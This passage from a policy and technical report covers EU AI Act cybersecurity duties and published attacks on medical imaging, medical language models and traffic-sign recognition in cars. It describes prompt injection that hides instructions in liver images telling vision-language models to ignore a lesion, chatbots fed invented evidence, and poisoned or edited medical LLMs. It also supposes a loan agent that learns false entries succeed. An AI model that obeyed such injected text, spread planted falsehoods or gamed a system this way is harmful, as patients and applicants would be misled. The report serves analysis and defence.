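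| Decisions on eligibility for essential public benefits | High-risk by use | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components in cars | High-risk, but under vehicle law | No direct application |

The list covers less than the sector names suggest. For example, it omits car and home insurance pricing and the credit scoring of companies. A provider can also argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, unless it profiles individuals, as credit scoring normally does.

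The fraud exception exempts from Article 15 some of the systems that criminals have most reason to attack. A bank's credit model may come under the article while its model for detecting stolen cards does not, although banking law may impose other duties on both. The exception is part of the credit category, so a benefits agency cannot automatically rely on it for software that detects fraudulent claims.

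Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that only a few articles apply to cars and other products regulated the same way, and Article 15 is not one of them. Legislators intend to write corresponding requirements into vehicle law instead. Until they do, a carmaker's duties to protect its systems against attack come from existing vehicle law.

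### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use were due to begin on 2 August 2026 and now begin on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products were postponed by a year. The regulation's recitals attribute the postponements to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures.

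The postponement matters more for attacks than for accidents, because attackers' tools are improving. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the length of the hacking tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that rate continued, the tasks would become about ten times as long in 16 months.

The amendments kept the separate route for cars. The main addition is an article that lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in such products before the corresponding requirements are in place. The National Law Review confirms that credit scoring also stayed on the list. The main changes in law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), are later deadlines, new prohibitions, wider permission to process personal data when checking for bias, and more enforcement powers for the Commission's AI Office, none of which concerns the fraud exception.

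Two other changes could affect medical devices. The first concerns the definition of a safety component. A component now performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so software meant only for convenience or efficiency does not perform one. This gives providers some influence over the classification, but a component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger anyone's health. The change makes little difference to the X-ray tool, which is probably a medical device in its own right.

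The second change lets the Commission limit duties under Article 15 where the law on a product already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to decide which products and duties this affects. Medical device suppliers therefore know when they must comply but may not yet know the full extent of their duties.

### The draft cybersecurity standard as a procedure

EU product laws usually state a general goal and leave the technical detail to standards. The Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. If the Commission accepts a standard and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume the provider has met the legal duties the standard covers. Providers may use other methods, but must show that those methods are good enough.

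CEN-CENELEC's draft standard for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (May 2026). It sets out a procedure for meeting the duty, much like the one the hospital's security team followed.

The provider first describes what the system is for, where it operates and which assets need protection. For the X-ray tool, the description would include the portal, the archive and the quarterly retraining. The provider then identifies vulnerabilities specific to AI, such as the use of archived images as training data, and the threats that could exploit them, such as an employee who changes labels. Next, it determines which of the resulting risks matter and which it can accept.

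The provider then chooses measures under five headings against each kind of attack named in Article 15. The table applies these headings to the employee's backdoor, using examples that do not come from the draft.

| Heading | Possible measure against the backdoor |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Sign each image together with its label |
| Detect | Compare a random sample of the tool's answers with radiologists' own readings |
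| Respond | Suspend the tool and sort images by hand |
| Resolve | Remove the altered images and retrain the model |
| Control | Have radiologists read every image eventually, so that a wrong answer only causes a delay |

The last three headings mostly concern resilience.

The next step is testing, for which the draft has separate parts on poisoning resistance, adversarial inputs, confidentiality, and red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker and may combine several methods. The draft also covers which events in a system's life should trigger a test. For adversarial tests, it includes assumptions about what the attacker knows. The X-ray tool's opposite results against the clinic and the employee showed why these assumptions are essential. Finally, the provider compares the results with acceptance criteria and documents the whole process, including its instructions to deployers.

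CEN-CENELEC intend the draft to provide objective criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate, but it is unlikely to set one pass mark for every system. In its brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, expected standards to explain how providers should choose measures and test conditions, but doubted that they could prescribe how to measure robustness in every system. The draft also lets a provider replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another if it justifies the choice in its documentation. The draft's effect will therefore depend heavily on how critically assessors read those justifications.

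Some of the draft's wording could affect what providers test. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", although real attackers often make large, visible changes. Its definition of model evasion has no such limit, so a careful provider would test larger changes too. A note on cybersecurity risk, based on an existing information-security standard, refers to harm to "an organization", whereas the Joint Research Centre had wanted the AI Act's standards to focus on harm to individuals. The draft's introduction mentions health, safety and fundamental rights, but a provider that relied on the note alone could leave out patients' or claimants' losses.

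The draft excludes conventional cybersecurity, so a supplier could follow all of it and still leave the hospital exposed to the criminal gang, which does not attack the model.

### Who counts as an "unauthorised third party"

To list the relevant threats, a provider has to decide whose attacks Article 15(5) covers. The article uses the term "unauthorised third parties", which the Act does not define. One recital refers to "malicious third parties", and the draft standard repeats that phrase in its definition of cybersecurity.

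Insiders are the hardest case. On a narrow reading, the hospital's employee is not a third party, because they work for the deployer. On a wider reading, anyone who exceeds their permissions is unauthorised, and the employee had no permission to falsify labels. The wider reading fits the paragraph's reference to data poisoning better, because insiders often have the best access to training data. The draft also defines an attack by what someone attempts, without specifying who they must be. Even on the narrow reading, paragraph 1 would still require an appropriate level of cybersecurity, which is hard to reconcile with ignoring attacks by employees.

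The measures that stop insiders are often organisational, such as limits on who can edit the archive. Nolte and colleagues note that paragraph 4 requires organisational measures but paragraph 5 mentions only technical ones. The draft partly fills this gap because its scope covers both kinds.

Customers are third parties, and a customer with permission to submit an input does not have permission to manipulate the system with it. The draft's definition of direct prompt injection fits this view because it covers anyone who supplies crafted instructions to make a system act against its intended use. But under Article 15(5), the attacker must also exploit a vulnerability of the system. A loan applicant who invents a higher salary may not meet this condition, because the model may be working properly on false information.

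Nolte and colleagues propose treating a vulnerability as specific to AI if replacing the model with rules written by people would remove it. The false salary would also pass a written rule, so the way to prevent it is to check payslips. If the applicant instead found that an irrelevant change of wording raised the model's score, replacing the model would probably remove the weakness, and Article 15(5) should apply. Some cases will remain unclear, because people can also learn to exploit written rules.

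An AI agent is not a legal person, so the third party would normally be whoever directs it. If a criminal uses an agent to attack a bank's credit model, the criminal is the attacker. If a hidden instruction on a web page takes over a customer's legitimate agent, the attacker is whoever wrote the instruction.

It is less clear which paragraph applies when an agent manipulates a system without being told to. Suppose a customer asks an agent to get the cheapest loan, and the agent discovers by trial and error that certain false entries work. Since there may be no malicious person involved, paragraph 4 might apply instead. It covers errors that arise from interaction with "other systems", and the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other AI systems. The provider would then have to make the system "as resilient as possible", which is the stricter of the two standards.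 A provider would be wise to test for such behaviour in either case.

### Whether the standards are ready

CEN and CENELEC originally had until 30 April 2025 to deliver the standards. They submitted prEN 18282 for public enquiry on 7 May 2026. A June 2026 catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, listed the draft as not harmonised, with a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027. Comments from national standards bodies and others during the enquiry could change both the text and the date. After publication, the standard's reference must also appear in the Official Journal before providers can rely on it for the presumption of conformity.

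A separate standard is meant to cover accuracy and robustness, the other parts of Article 15. It was also unpublished in late July 2026, when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announced the first standard for the AI Act. That standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises and documents its work, so complying with it cannot show that a particular system resists attack.

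Providers of systems that are high-risk by use would have less than 11 months between the forecast publication of prEN 18282 and their deadline. They can start with ETSI EN 304 223, which another European standards body has already published. According to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026), it sets out 13 principles across five phases, from design to the end of a system's life, and covers poisoning and indirect prompt injection. It is a sensible baseline, but it does not replace the standards the Commission requested for the Act.

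Standards will largely determine what "appropriate" means in practice, so it matters who writes them. The Commission's request called for small companies and representatives of society to take part, as well as large firms. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission to make the process more transparent. Patients and benefit claimants have a direct interest in the acceptance criteria but are much less likely than suppliers to have an expert on the committee.

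### The voluntary approach in the United States

The United States has no general federal law equivalent to Article 15. NIST provides voluntary guidance, and some sectors have binding rules. Vassilev and colleagues state that their NIST taxonomy creates no legal requirement and no legal defence. Following it therefore gives an American supplier no automatic protection in court, whereas a European provider can rely on the presumption of conformity once the standards are in place.

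NIST reasonably declines to recommend a tolerable level of risk, since an error rate that is harmless in a spam filter could kill patients in a hospital. The EU has not set a number either. If the X-ray supplier decides to tolerate attacks that move up to 2 percent of images into the wrong group, NIST's guidance leaves that decision to the supplier and its customers. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the supplier will have to justify the figure in its documentation, and an authority will be able to reject it.

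## Attacks on medical images, records and chatbots

Medical data go through many steps before a doctor acts on them. A scanner sends its images to an archive, and the doctor's viewing software and any AI tool fetch them from there. Staff type notes into an electronic record. Language models, which learned much of their medicine from internet text, summarise those notes or answer patients' questions. An attacker could alter the data at any of these points. A clinician is much more likely to notice an alteration that changes what a person sees than one that changes only what a model calculates.

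### Scans that show a false disease

A CT scanner combines X-ray pictures from many angles into a three-dimensional image of the body. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) showed that software could automatically add signs of lung cancer to such a scan or remove them. The software cuts a small cube out of the scan, erases the middle and uses a neural network to fill the gap. The researchers trained one network on cubes that contained large tumours, so it fills every gap with a tumour, and another on cubes with only tiny, harmless spots, so it fills the gap with healthy-looking tissue. The software then adds noise like the scanner's own and pastes the cube back. The training images came from 888 public scans, and each network took 26 hours to train on one graphics card.

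Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience then read 80 scans without knowing that anyone had altered them. The researchers gave the same scans to an AI model that had won a $1 million competition for diagnosing lung cancer. The table shows the results, counted by patient.

| Scans | Result | Three radiologists | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 unaltered, healthy | Found no cancer | 30 of 30 readings | 10 of 10 |
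| 10 unaltered, with cancer | Found the cancer | 29 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| 30 with cancer added | Reported cancer | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| 30 with cancer removed | Missed the cancer | 81 of 90 | 26 of 30 |

The radiologists therefore missed 90 percent of the removed cancers. The paper's text gives higher figures, 94 percent in the introduction and 95.8 percent in the results. According to the paper, the AI failed completely. The radiologists were almost perfect on genuine scans but failed on most of the altered ones. One remarked on some noise in one scan, and nobody reported anything else unusual. The radiologists thought a third of the added tumours called for immediate surgery or a biopsy.

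The researchers then explained the attack and asked the radiologists to find the fakes among 20 more scans. According to the results section, adding cancers still worked 70 percent of the time and removing them 90 percent. The radiologists also mistook genuine findings for fakes and had little confidence in their answers, so warning staff would help only a little. A cruder attack, which used software to paste real tumours into ten healthy scans, was much less successful. One of the radiologists recognised all ten fakes, but also rejected three of ten genuine scans.

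The trial probably overstates how often the attack would change a patient's treatment. Participants looked for lung nodules on a scan, whereas a hospital doctor can also consult earlier scans and other tests. If an attacker added a tumour to the scan, a biopsy would show healthy tissue. Removing a real tumour from the scan is more dangerous because a doctor who sees a clean scan has no reason to order another test.

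An attacker first has to reach the scans. With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues entered its radiology department at night and, in 30 seconds, connected a small computer between the CT scanner and the archive. They could read and change the scans because the hospital's network sent them unencrypted. The archive's supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that encryption was "not common practice". Some attackers would not need to enter the building, since a quick search found 842 archive servers that anyone could reach from the internet. Insiders have even easier access. An attacker might want to frighten a politician into resigning, sabotage a drug trial, support a false insurance claim, or demand a ransom for revealing which scans are false.

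The researchers think the best way to detect tampering is a digital signature from the scanner. The standard file format for medical images can already store one, and some suppliers offered the feature, but in 2019 the researchers had never seen an archive use it.

### Changes too small for a doctor to see

An attacker can also leave the visible content of an image unchanged and mislead only the model. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built three models by retraining a standard image network to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays or melanoma in pictures of moles. They used no defences.

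Their white-box attack changed each value in an image by at most 0.02, in 20 steps, and people could not see the difference. For the black-box attack, they calculated the changes on a separately trained model of the same design and tried them on the target. They also tested visible patches covering part of the image. The table gives the share of images each model classified correctly.

| Images | Eye disease | Collapsed lung | Melanoma |
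|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Calculated patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch made from an ordinary medical image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The last row shows that an ordinary patch of the same size did far less damage, so most of the damage came from the calculated pattern. The attacker in this black-box test knew the model's design, which is more than such attackers usually know. The researchers argue that this assumption is reasonable because most successful medical image models start from a few public networks and developers often publish the design.

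A doctor who looks at one of these altered images sees an ordinary mole or lung and can still reach the right diagnosis, which was not possible with the altered CT scans. Human review is therefore a safeguard against this attack, as long as the reviewer looks at the image and doesn't simply defer to the machine. It is weakest in borderline cases. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, point out that specialists often disagree about such images, so an attacker who alters only these can repeatedly change the result without leaving an obvious error.

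Their article in *Science* deals mainly with motives. If a regulator let an algorithm measure whether a new drug had shrunk patients' tumours, the drug's maker could gain by altering the scans taken after treatment. A doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid painkiller might expect an insurer to refuse it because of a model's risk score, and choose phrases for the record that lower the score. Relying on clinicians to notice the manipulation would be pointless here, because the clinician is the one doing it.

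Finlayson and colleagues propose that scanners and cameras store a hash of each image, a short code calculated from the file, when they capture it. Comparing hashes later would reveal any change to the file, but not a patch stuck on the camera's lens, because the patch would already be in the picture when the camera calculated the hash.

### Instructions hidden in images

Newer systems accept images and text together, so attackers can put instructions in either. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) gave general-purpose models images of a liver with a cancerous lesion, along with an instruction to ignore the lesion. They placed the instruction in the accompanying text, in the medical image itself, or in another image sent at a different point in the conversation. All the models they tested were vulnerable.

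The researchers first measured how often each model found the lesion without an attack, because a miss that would have happened anyway could otherwise be mistaken for a successful attack. Even without an attack, the models were not very dependable, and all of them sometimes described a spleen, kidneys or pancreas that the picture did not show. The researchers dropped one of Google's models from the experiment because its safeguards refused radiology images. Such a refusal is a crude defence, but it prevents this kind of misuse.

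The attacker only needs to be able to add words to an image, without access to the model or any mathematics. Medical images often include printed text such as a name or date, so a few extra characters may not attract attention, and an attacker can make them too faint or small to read easily. As with Finlayson's altered images, a radiologist who examined the liver would still see the lesion. The danger is greater if the model drafts the report and a busy doctor checks only the wording.

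*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) extends this research to systems that advise surgeons. Surgeons have less time to check advice during an operation than radiologists have when writing a report, and some surgical decisions are hard to reverse.

### False details in records and conversations

Text in a medical record can mislead a language model without containing any instruction. Medical Economics (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers put an invented medical detail into language models' input. The models endorsed the detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid 66 percent of the time on average, and 44 percent when the researchers warned them to be careful. Setting the models to give less varied answers made little difference.

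Referring clinics, hospital staff and patients who fill in forms can all put false details into a record. A filter that searches for hidden commands would miss them, because a false diagnosis looks like any other diagnosis. A clinician who knows the patient might notice the error in the original note, but may find it harder to recognise in a model's fluent summary. A typing mistake could have the same effect as a deliberate attack.

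When chatbots advise patients directly, no clinician reviews the advice first. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports on 216 simulated conversations between patients and commercial models. The simulated attacker could tamper with what passed between the patient's screen and the model, so the patient was the victim. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes 12 medical scenarios, three models and two methods of attack. One method used details about the patient to distort the model's judgement, and the other supplied plausible but invented evidence.

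The attacks succeeded in 94.4 percent of all trials and in 91.7 percent of those with the most dangerous scenarios, such as recommending thalidomide or similar drugs during pregnancy. The models' safety training therefore gave hardly more protection where the harm was greatest. The bad advice often continued later in the conversation, and both the developers' flagship models and their cheaper ones were vulnerable.

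These rates apply to an attacker who already controls the channel, and they do not measure how many patients would follow the advice. Several developers have since released new models, so today's rates may differ. But a pregnant woman who asks a chatbot about nausea has little reason to suspect that a stranger has changed the conversation, and a pharmacist may be the first person who can stop her from following the advice.

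### False facts in the training data

An attacker can act even before the hospital has chosen a model. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted false medical information in a popular collection of training text and trained models on the result. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the false text made up 0.001 percent of the training data in the main experiment. In a collection of 100 billion words, that would be a million words, or about ten long books, and anyone who can publish web pages could produce it. The review describes the method as cheap and technically simple.

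The poisoned models gave 4.8 percent more harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them, but their scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. A general benchmark covers many subjects, so falsehoods about one of them may barely affect the score. If two of 1,000 questions concern a particular vaccine, a model poisoned only on that subject loses at most 0.2 percentage points. A hospital that chose its model by benchmark score would see no difference between the clean and poisoned versions. Its doctors would probably not notice the poisoning either, because the extra errors are few and the model answers other questions as well as before.

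Alber and colleagues propose checking the model's answers instead of its training data. Their check uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores medical facts as links, such as those between a drug and the diseases it treats. Software compares the medical statements in an answer with these links and flags any that the database does not support. In their test, the check caught 91.9 percent of the harmful answers, and about four-fifths of the answers it flagged were harmful. A smaller share of flagged answers would be harmful in daily use if harmful answers were rarer than in the test. The check would also raise false alarms about new treatments until someone added them to the database. The method's main advantage is that poisoning web pages does not change the database.

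An attacker who can edit a finished model can add false information without poisoning its training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) planted false medical facts by changing 1.1 percent of a model's parameters, and its performance on other tasks was preserved. This is a risk for hospitals that download free models from unofficial sources. A digital signature from the original developer would reveal the change, just as a signature on a scan would reveal tampering.

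### Why hospitals have reported so few attacks

Almost all of this evidence comes from researchers, which is a reasonable objection to it. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in healthcare, and the evidence since then also consists mainly of experiments. Criminals do attack hospitals, and Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) describes healthcare as one of their favourite targets. But a criminal who has broken into a hospital's network can encrypt its files and demand money, which is easier than altering scans.

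The strength of the objection depends on whether hospitals would recognise an attack. Victims of ransomware know they have been attacked, but an altered scan looks like a medical error. Doctors will probably blame a misleading scan if a biopsy finds no cancer, and a missed diagnosis if a patient returns a year later with an advanced tumour. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 lung cancers a year and its radiologists miss 3 percent of them, close to the rate for unaltered scans in the CT study. It would expect 30 missed cancers a year, but chance alone could produce anything from about 20 to 40. An attacker who removed five cancers from scans would raise the expected total to 35, which would not look suspicious because it is within that range.

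It is fairly safe to conclude from the lack of reports that hospitals do not face mass tampering with scans. A large campaign would probably come to light, because many patients have repeat scans and biopsies, and an extortionist has to reveal the attack to collect the money. The lack of reports does not rule out a few attacks on chosen patients, or harmful chatbot conversations that no clinician reads.

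If hospitals stored hashes of their scans, they could check a random sample for later changes without having to recognise an attack by eye. Storing hashes costs little compared with building a robust model, and it does not reduce diagnostic accuracy. Finlayson and colleagues favour small steps such as this one, and warn that heavy regulation this early could lock in the wrong threat model.

### What device rules require of a threat model

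*Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) is the current guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on the security information that manufacturers should submit before they sell a device. It states that nobody can calculate the likelihood of a cyber incident from past data, and it asks manufacturers to assess exploitability, meaning how readily an attacker could use a weakness, without waiting for evidence of frequent attacks. If a hired tester can exploit a weakness today, the manufacturer should expect attackers to exploit it more easily over the device's lifetime. By contrast, the cost equation of Raff and colleagues needs an estimate of the share of inputs that are attacks.

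The guidance recommends threat modelling throughout the design process. The threat model should cover the whole system around the device, including hospital networks, other devices and the servers that deliver updates. Manufacturers should state their assumptions, and the FDA suggests assuming that an adversary controls the hospital's network and can alter, block or resend data. Mirsky and colleagues gained this kind of access in 30 seconds. The threat model should also include risks from suppliers, manufacture, maintenance and disposal of the device.

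The guidance, including these recommendations, is not binding. Section 524B of the US device law is binding, and since March 2023 it has applied to new submissions for devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. It requires manufacturers to have processes that give reasonable assurance of security and to provide a list of the software components. According to NSF (2026), the February 2026 edition of the guidance added no new technical requirements and mainly aligned the text with new quality-management rules.

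The FDA states that its security objectives apply to devices with AI, but its passage on threat modelling does not mention adversarial examples or poisoned training data. A manufacturer could cover poisoning under supplier risks. The assumption that the network is hostile covers a scan that someone alters on its way to the archive, but not a patch on a lens or a false note from a legitimate user. A careful manufacturer would therefore need to add attacks on models to its threat model. General-purpose chatbots may fall outside these rules if their developers do not market them for medical use.

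Medical devices must meet security requirements to be sold in the EU. *Medical Device Cybersecurity*, an industry guide (Chen, 2026), covers the cybersecurity duties in the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 alongside the American ones. Under the regulation, manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art and include information security in their risk management. They must also specify the hardware, network and security measures that the software needs, including protection against unauthorised access. Hospitals can then see what they have to provide. But a manufacturer might be tempted to specify a secure network and then assume that every hospital has one, which the FDA tells manufacturers not to do. Neither rule mentions attacks on AI models as specifically as Article 15 of the AI Act does.

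### Keeping patients safe during an attack

The FDA counts delayed diagnosis and treatment as patient harm, and cites a 2020 ransomware attack that forced a German hospital to send patients elsewhere. A medical system that shuts down whenever it detects something odd may protect its data but still harm patients, so robustness in healthcare has to include the ability to keep treating people.

Suppose a hospital's viewing software refuses to open any scan without a valid digital signature. Many hospitals have old equipment that cannot encrypt data, and some scanners would probably be unable to sign their scans. A faulty certificate could also block the scan of a stroke patient, who needs treatment within hours. The hospital would do better to show such scans with a clear warning and ask for independent evidence, such as a second scan or a biopsy, before any operation that can wait. An attacker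 could still remove the signatures, but the warning would alert staff.

Slow updates make it risky to depend on a defence inside the model. Finlayson and colleagues report that most American hospitals in 2013 still used disease codes from 1978, although a revised version had existed since 1990. Large hospitals needed up to $20 million and 15 years to switch. A defence that researchers break next year might remain in a hospital for a decade, so the FDA lists the ability to update a device quickly and securely among its five security objectives. A hospital also needs safeguards that it can change without the supplier, such as rules on who may edit the archive.

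Hospitals should also limit how much accuracy they give up for protection, because a defended model's extra errors can harm patients even when nobody attacks it. Finlayson and colleagues call this an ethical conundrum and ask developers to state the trade-off openly. When a doctor always checks a tool's results against the image, the evidence favours using the more accurate model with signed scans and a manual fallback that staff have practised. The case for a robust model is stronger when a tool works without a doctor. The FDA first allowed such a tool in 2018, to detect diabetic eye disease.

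## Attacks on semi-autonomous vehicles

A semi-autonomous vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates by itself for part of a journey and relies on a person for the rest. The industry's scale of automation runs from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the driver must always watch the road. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. A level 4 vehicle, such as a robotaxi, needs no driver within a limited area. A driver may have only a second or two to correct the car, whereas a radiologist who doubts a scan can order another one.

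### From the sensors to the brakes

Cameras are the only sensors on the car that can read a road sign. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance and speed of whatever reflects them. It works in fog but gives a coarse picture. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a cloud of three-dimensional points. Robotaxis usually have lidar, but many private cars do not.

Recognition models find vehicles, people and signs in the sensor data, and the car combines the results from its sensors. Tracking software follows each object from one frame to the next, so missing an object in a single frame rarely matters. A planner predicts what the objects will do and chooses a path and speed, and a controller operates the steering and brakes.

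An attack on a sensor causes a crash only if its effect persists through all these steps. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, traces each published attack through them. For example, hiding an object from the lidar can lead to a collision if the car gives more weight to its lidar than to its other sensors and the attacker keeps up the attack at close range with few interruptions.

### What an attacker at the roadside can and cannot do

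An attacker at the roadside can put stickers on a sign, hang up a poster or aim a laser at passing cars, but cannot change a car's software or read its model's parameters. They can buy or rent a car of the same type to practise on, or prepare the attack on a public research model and hope that it also works on the car.

The attacker has little control over the car's speed or the light, and the sign or poster has to work from many distances and angles. A poster affects every passing car that has a vulnerable system, so it suits someone who wants disruption more than someone targeting a particular victim. A laser can be aimed at one car, but somebody has to build and operate the equipment.

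### Tests of published sign attacks on commercial cars

In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues showed that printed stickers could make research models miss a stop sign. The result became the standard example of an adversarial attack, but for years hardly anyone tested such stickers on production cars.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran the first large-scale test of such attacks. They used four cars from model years 2023 or 2024, made by brands popular in the US. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which gave five functions to attack. The researchers reproduced three published methods of hiding a sign, prepared each on two research models, and tried every version against every function, for a total of 30 combinations. They drove past each sign three times.

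| Method of hiding a sign | Success on unfamiliar models, according to the original paper | Combinations that worked on the commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers of Eykholt and colleagues (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| "SIB" (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| "FTE" (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The two successful combinations both targeted the stop-sign function of the same car, and each worked in all three runs. No attack worked against any speed-limit function. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers. The method with the best published results failed completely, while the oldest method, which had the worst published results, worked against a current car in all three runs. A published success rate on research models is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular car is vulnerable.

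The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This seems high, because they tested only one model per brand but counted every car those brands sold, as well as those of a fifth brand that they included to keep the tested cars anonymous.

They also drove at only 5 miles per hour, for safety, on the roof of a car park. A slow car has more time to recognise a sign, so hiding one may be easier at normal speed.

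### How a car's memory of a sign changes the result

Wang and colleagues think one reason for the low success rate is a feature they call spatial memorization: once the car has recognised a sign, it stores the sign and its position until it has driven past. Ordinary object tracking discards a hidden object within about three seconds. To test for spatial memorization, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as though the sign were there.

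If a car remembers a sign after recognising it once, an attacker can create a false sign by fooling the car only once, but to hide a real sign, the attacker has to keep fooling the car for as long as the sign is in view.

Suppose the car takes 20 pictures as it approaches, each picture is independent of the others, and the car stores a sign after recognising it once. Stickers that hide a real sign in 95 percent of pictures have a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of hiding it in all 20. A poster that the car misclassifies as a sign in only 5 percent of pictures has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of being misclassified at least once. The poster attack is therefore more likely to succeed, although it works in far fewer individual pictures.

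Real pictures are not independent. If glare spoils the stickers in one picture, it will probably spoil them in the next. If the attack either succeeded in all 20 pictures or failed in all of them, the chance of hiding the sign would be 95 percent and the chance of creating a false one 5 percent. The true figures lie between these and the figures for independent pictures.

Wang and colleagues use the same reasoning in two measures, one for hiding attacks (SysHA) and one for attacks that make a sign appear (SysAA). They divide the approach into n equal stretches and measure the attack's success rate per picture in each, written fᵢ. The measures are

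SysHA = ∏ fᵢ^(d/(nvt)) and SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(nvt)).

Here ∏ means multiplying together the values for all the stretches, d is the distance from which the car can recognise the sign, v is its speed, and t is how long it must see a sign to memorise it, so d/(vt) is the number of chances the car gets. With d at 30 metres and t at one second, a car has about 2.7 chances at 25 miles per hour and 13.4 at 5 miles per hour. A hiding attack that works 95 percent of the time at every distance would succeed overall 87 percent of the time at the higher speed and 50 percent at the lower one. Like the example with 20 pictures, the formulas assume the chances are independent.

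The older attacks score very differently on the new measures. Even with full knowledge of the model, the 2018 stickers scored only 6.6 percent on SysHA, although they hid a stop sign in 56.8 percent of pictures on average. They worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but in only a tenth of pictures between 5 and 10 metres, where the car would probably recognise the sign. SIB's hiding attack scored 45.1 percent and its appearing attack 87.6 percent, although the hiding attack's success rate per picture was about three times as high.

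SysHA may understate the danger, because it counts an attack as failed if the car recognises the sign at any point before passing it. At 35 miles per hour, a car needs more than 15 metres of hard braking to stop, so an attack that delays recognition until the car is 10 metres from a stop sign still prevents it from stopping in time.

Memory also cannot fully explain the results on the commercial cars. The one car without this kind of memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the only car on which any attack succeeded had it. The makers' models probably differ in other ways that outsiders cannot see.

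### Posters that only a car reads as signs

If appearing attacks are easier, DiffSign, a newer method, matters more than the older sticker attacks. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which uses an image generator to make pictures that look like street art or a logo to people but that a recognition model classifies as a traffic sign. The researchers made the pictures with a white-box attack on one model and left out telltale features such as the word "STOP". Such a picture can go on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van, so the attacker does not have to touch a real sign.

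The researchers printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. Across all conditions, the model used to make the posters detected the false sign in 83.3 percent of frames. The false stop sign worked in 85.4 percent of frames in sunshine but only 47.8 percent at night, while the false speed limit sign worked in more than 96 percent of frames in all lighting conditions. In a separate digital test on eight recognition models, DiffSign had an average success rate of 82.7 percent, compared with 15.3 and 17.0 percent for two older methods.

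They then drove commercial cars past posters imitating a 5 km/h speed limit sign or a children crossing sign. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97 percent of runs. The figure for hiding attacks was 6.67 percent, and spatial memorization would help to explain the gap. The test covered only two cars, on a sunny afternoon.

A wrong number on a display does little harm unless the car acts on it. A car that suddenly slows to 5 km/h on a motorway could cause a rear-end collision. In a simulator, a car controlled by driving software stopped for the false stop sign in all ten runs. It never stopped for the older false signs, because it recognised them only when it was too close.

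People would not necessarily notice the posters. Of 121 people who saw the pictures, 21 percent thought they contained a real sign. Only 41 percent thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life. Many people would therefore find a poster odd, but a driver passing it would have little reason to report it.

### Attacks on lidar

Because lidar measures reflected laser light, an attacker with a laser can interfere with it. In an injection attack, carefully timed pulses create points where there is no object. In a removal attack, the pulses overwhelm the real reflections so that an object disappears. According to *SLAMSpoof* (2025), the best removal attack can erase almost all points across 80 degrees of the lidar's view.

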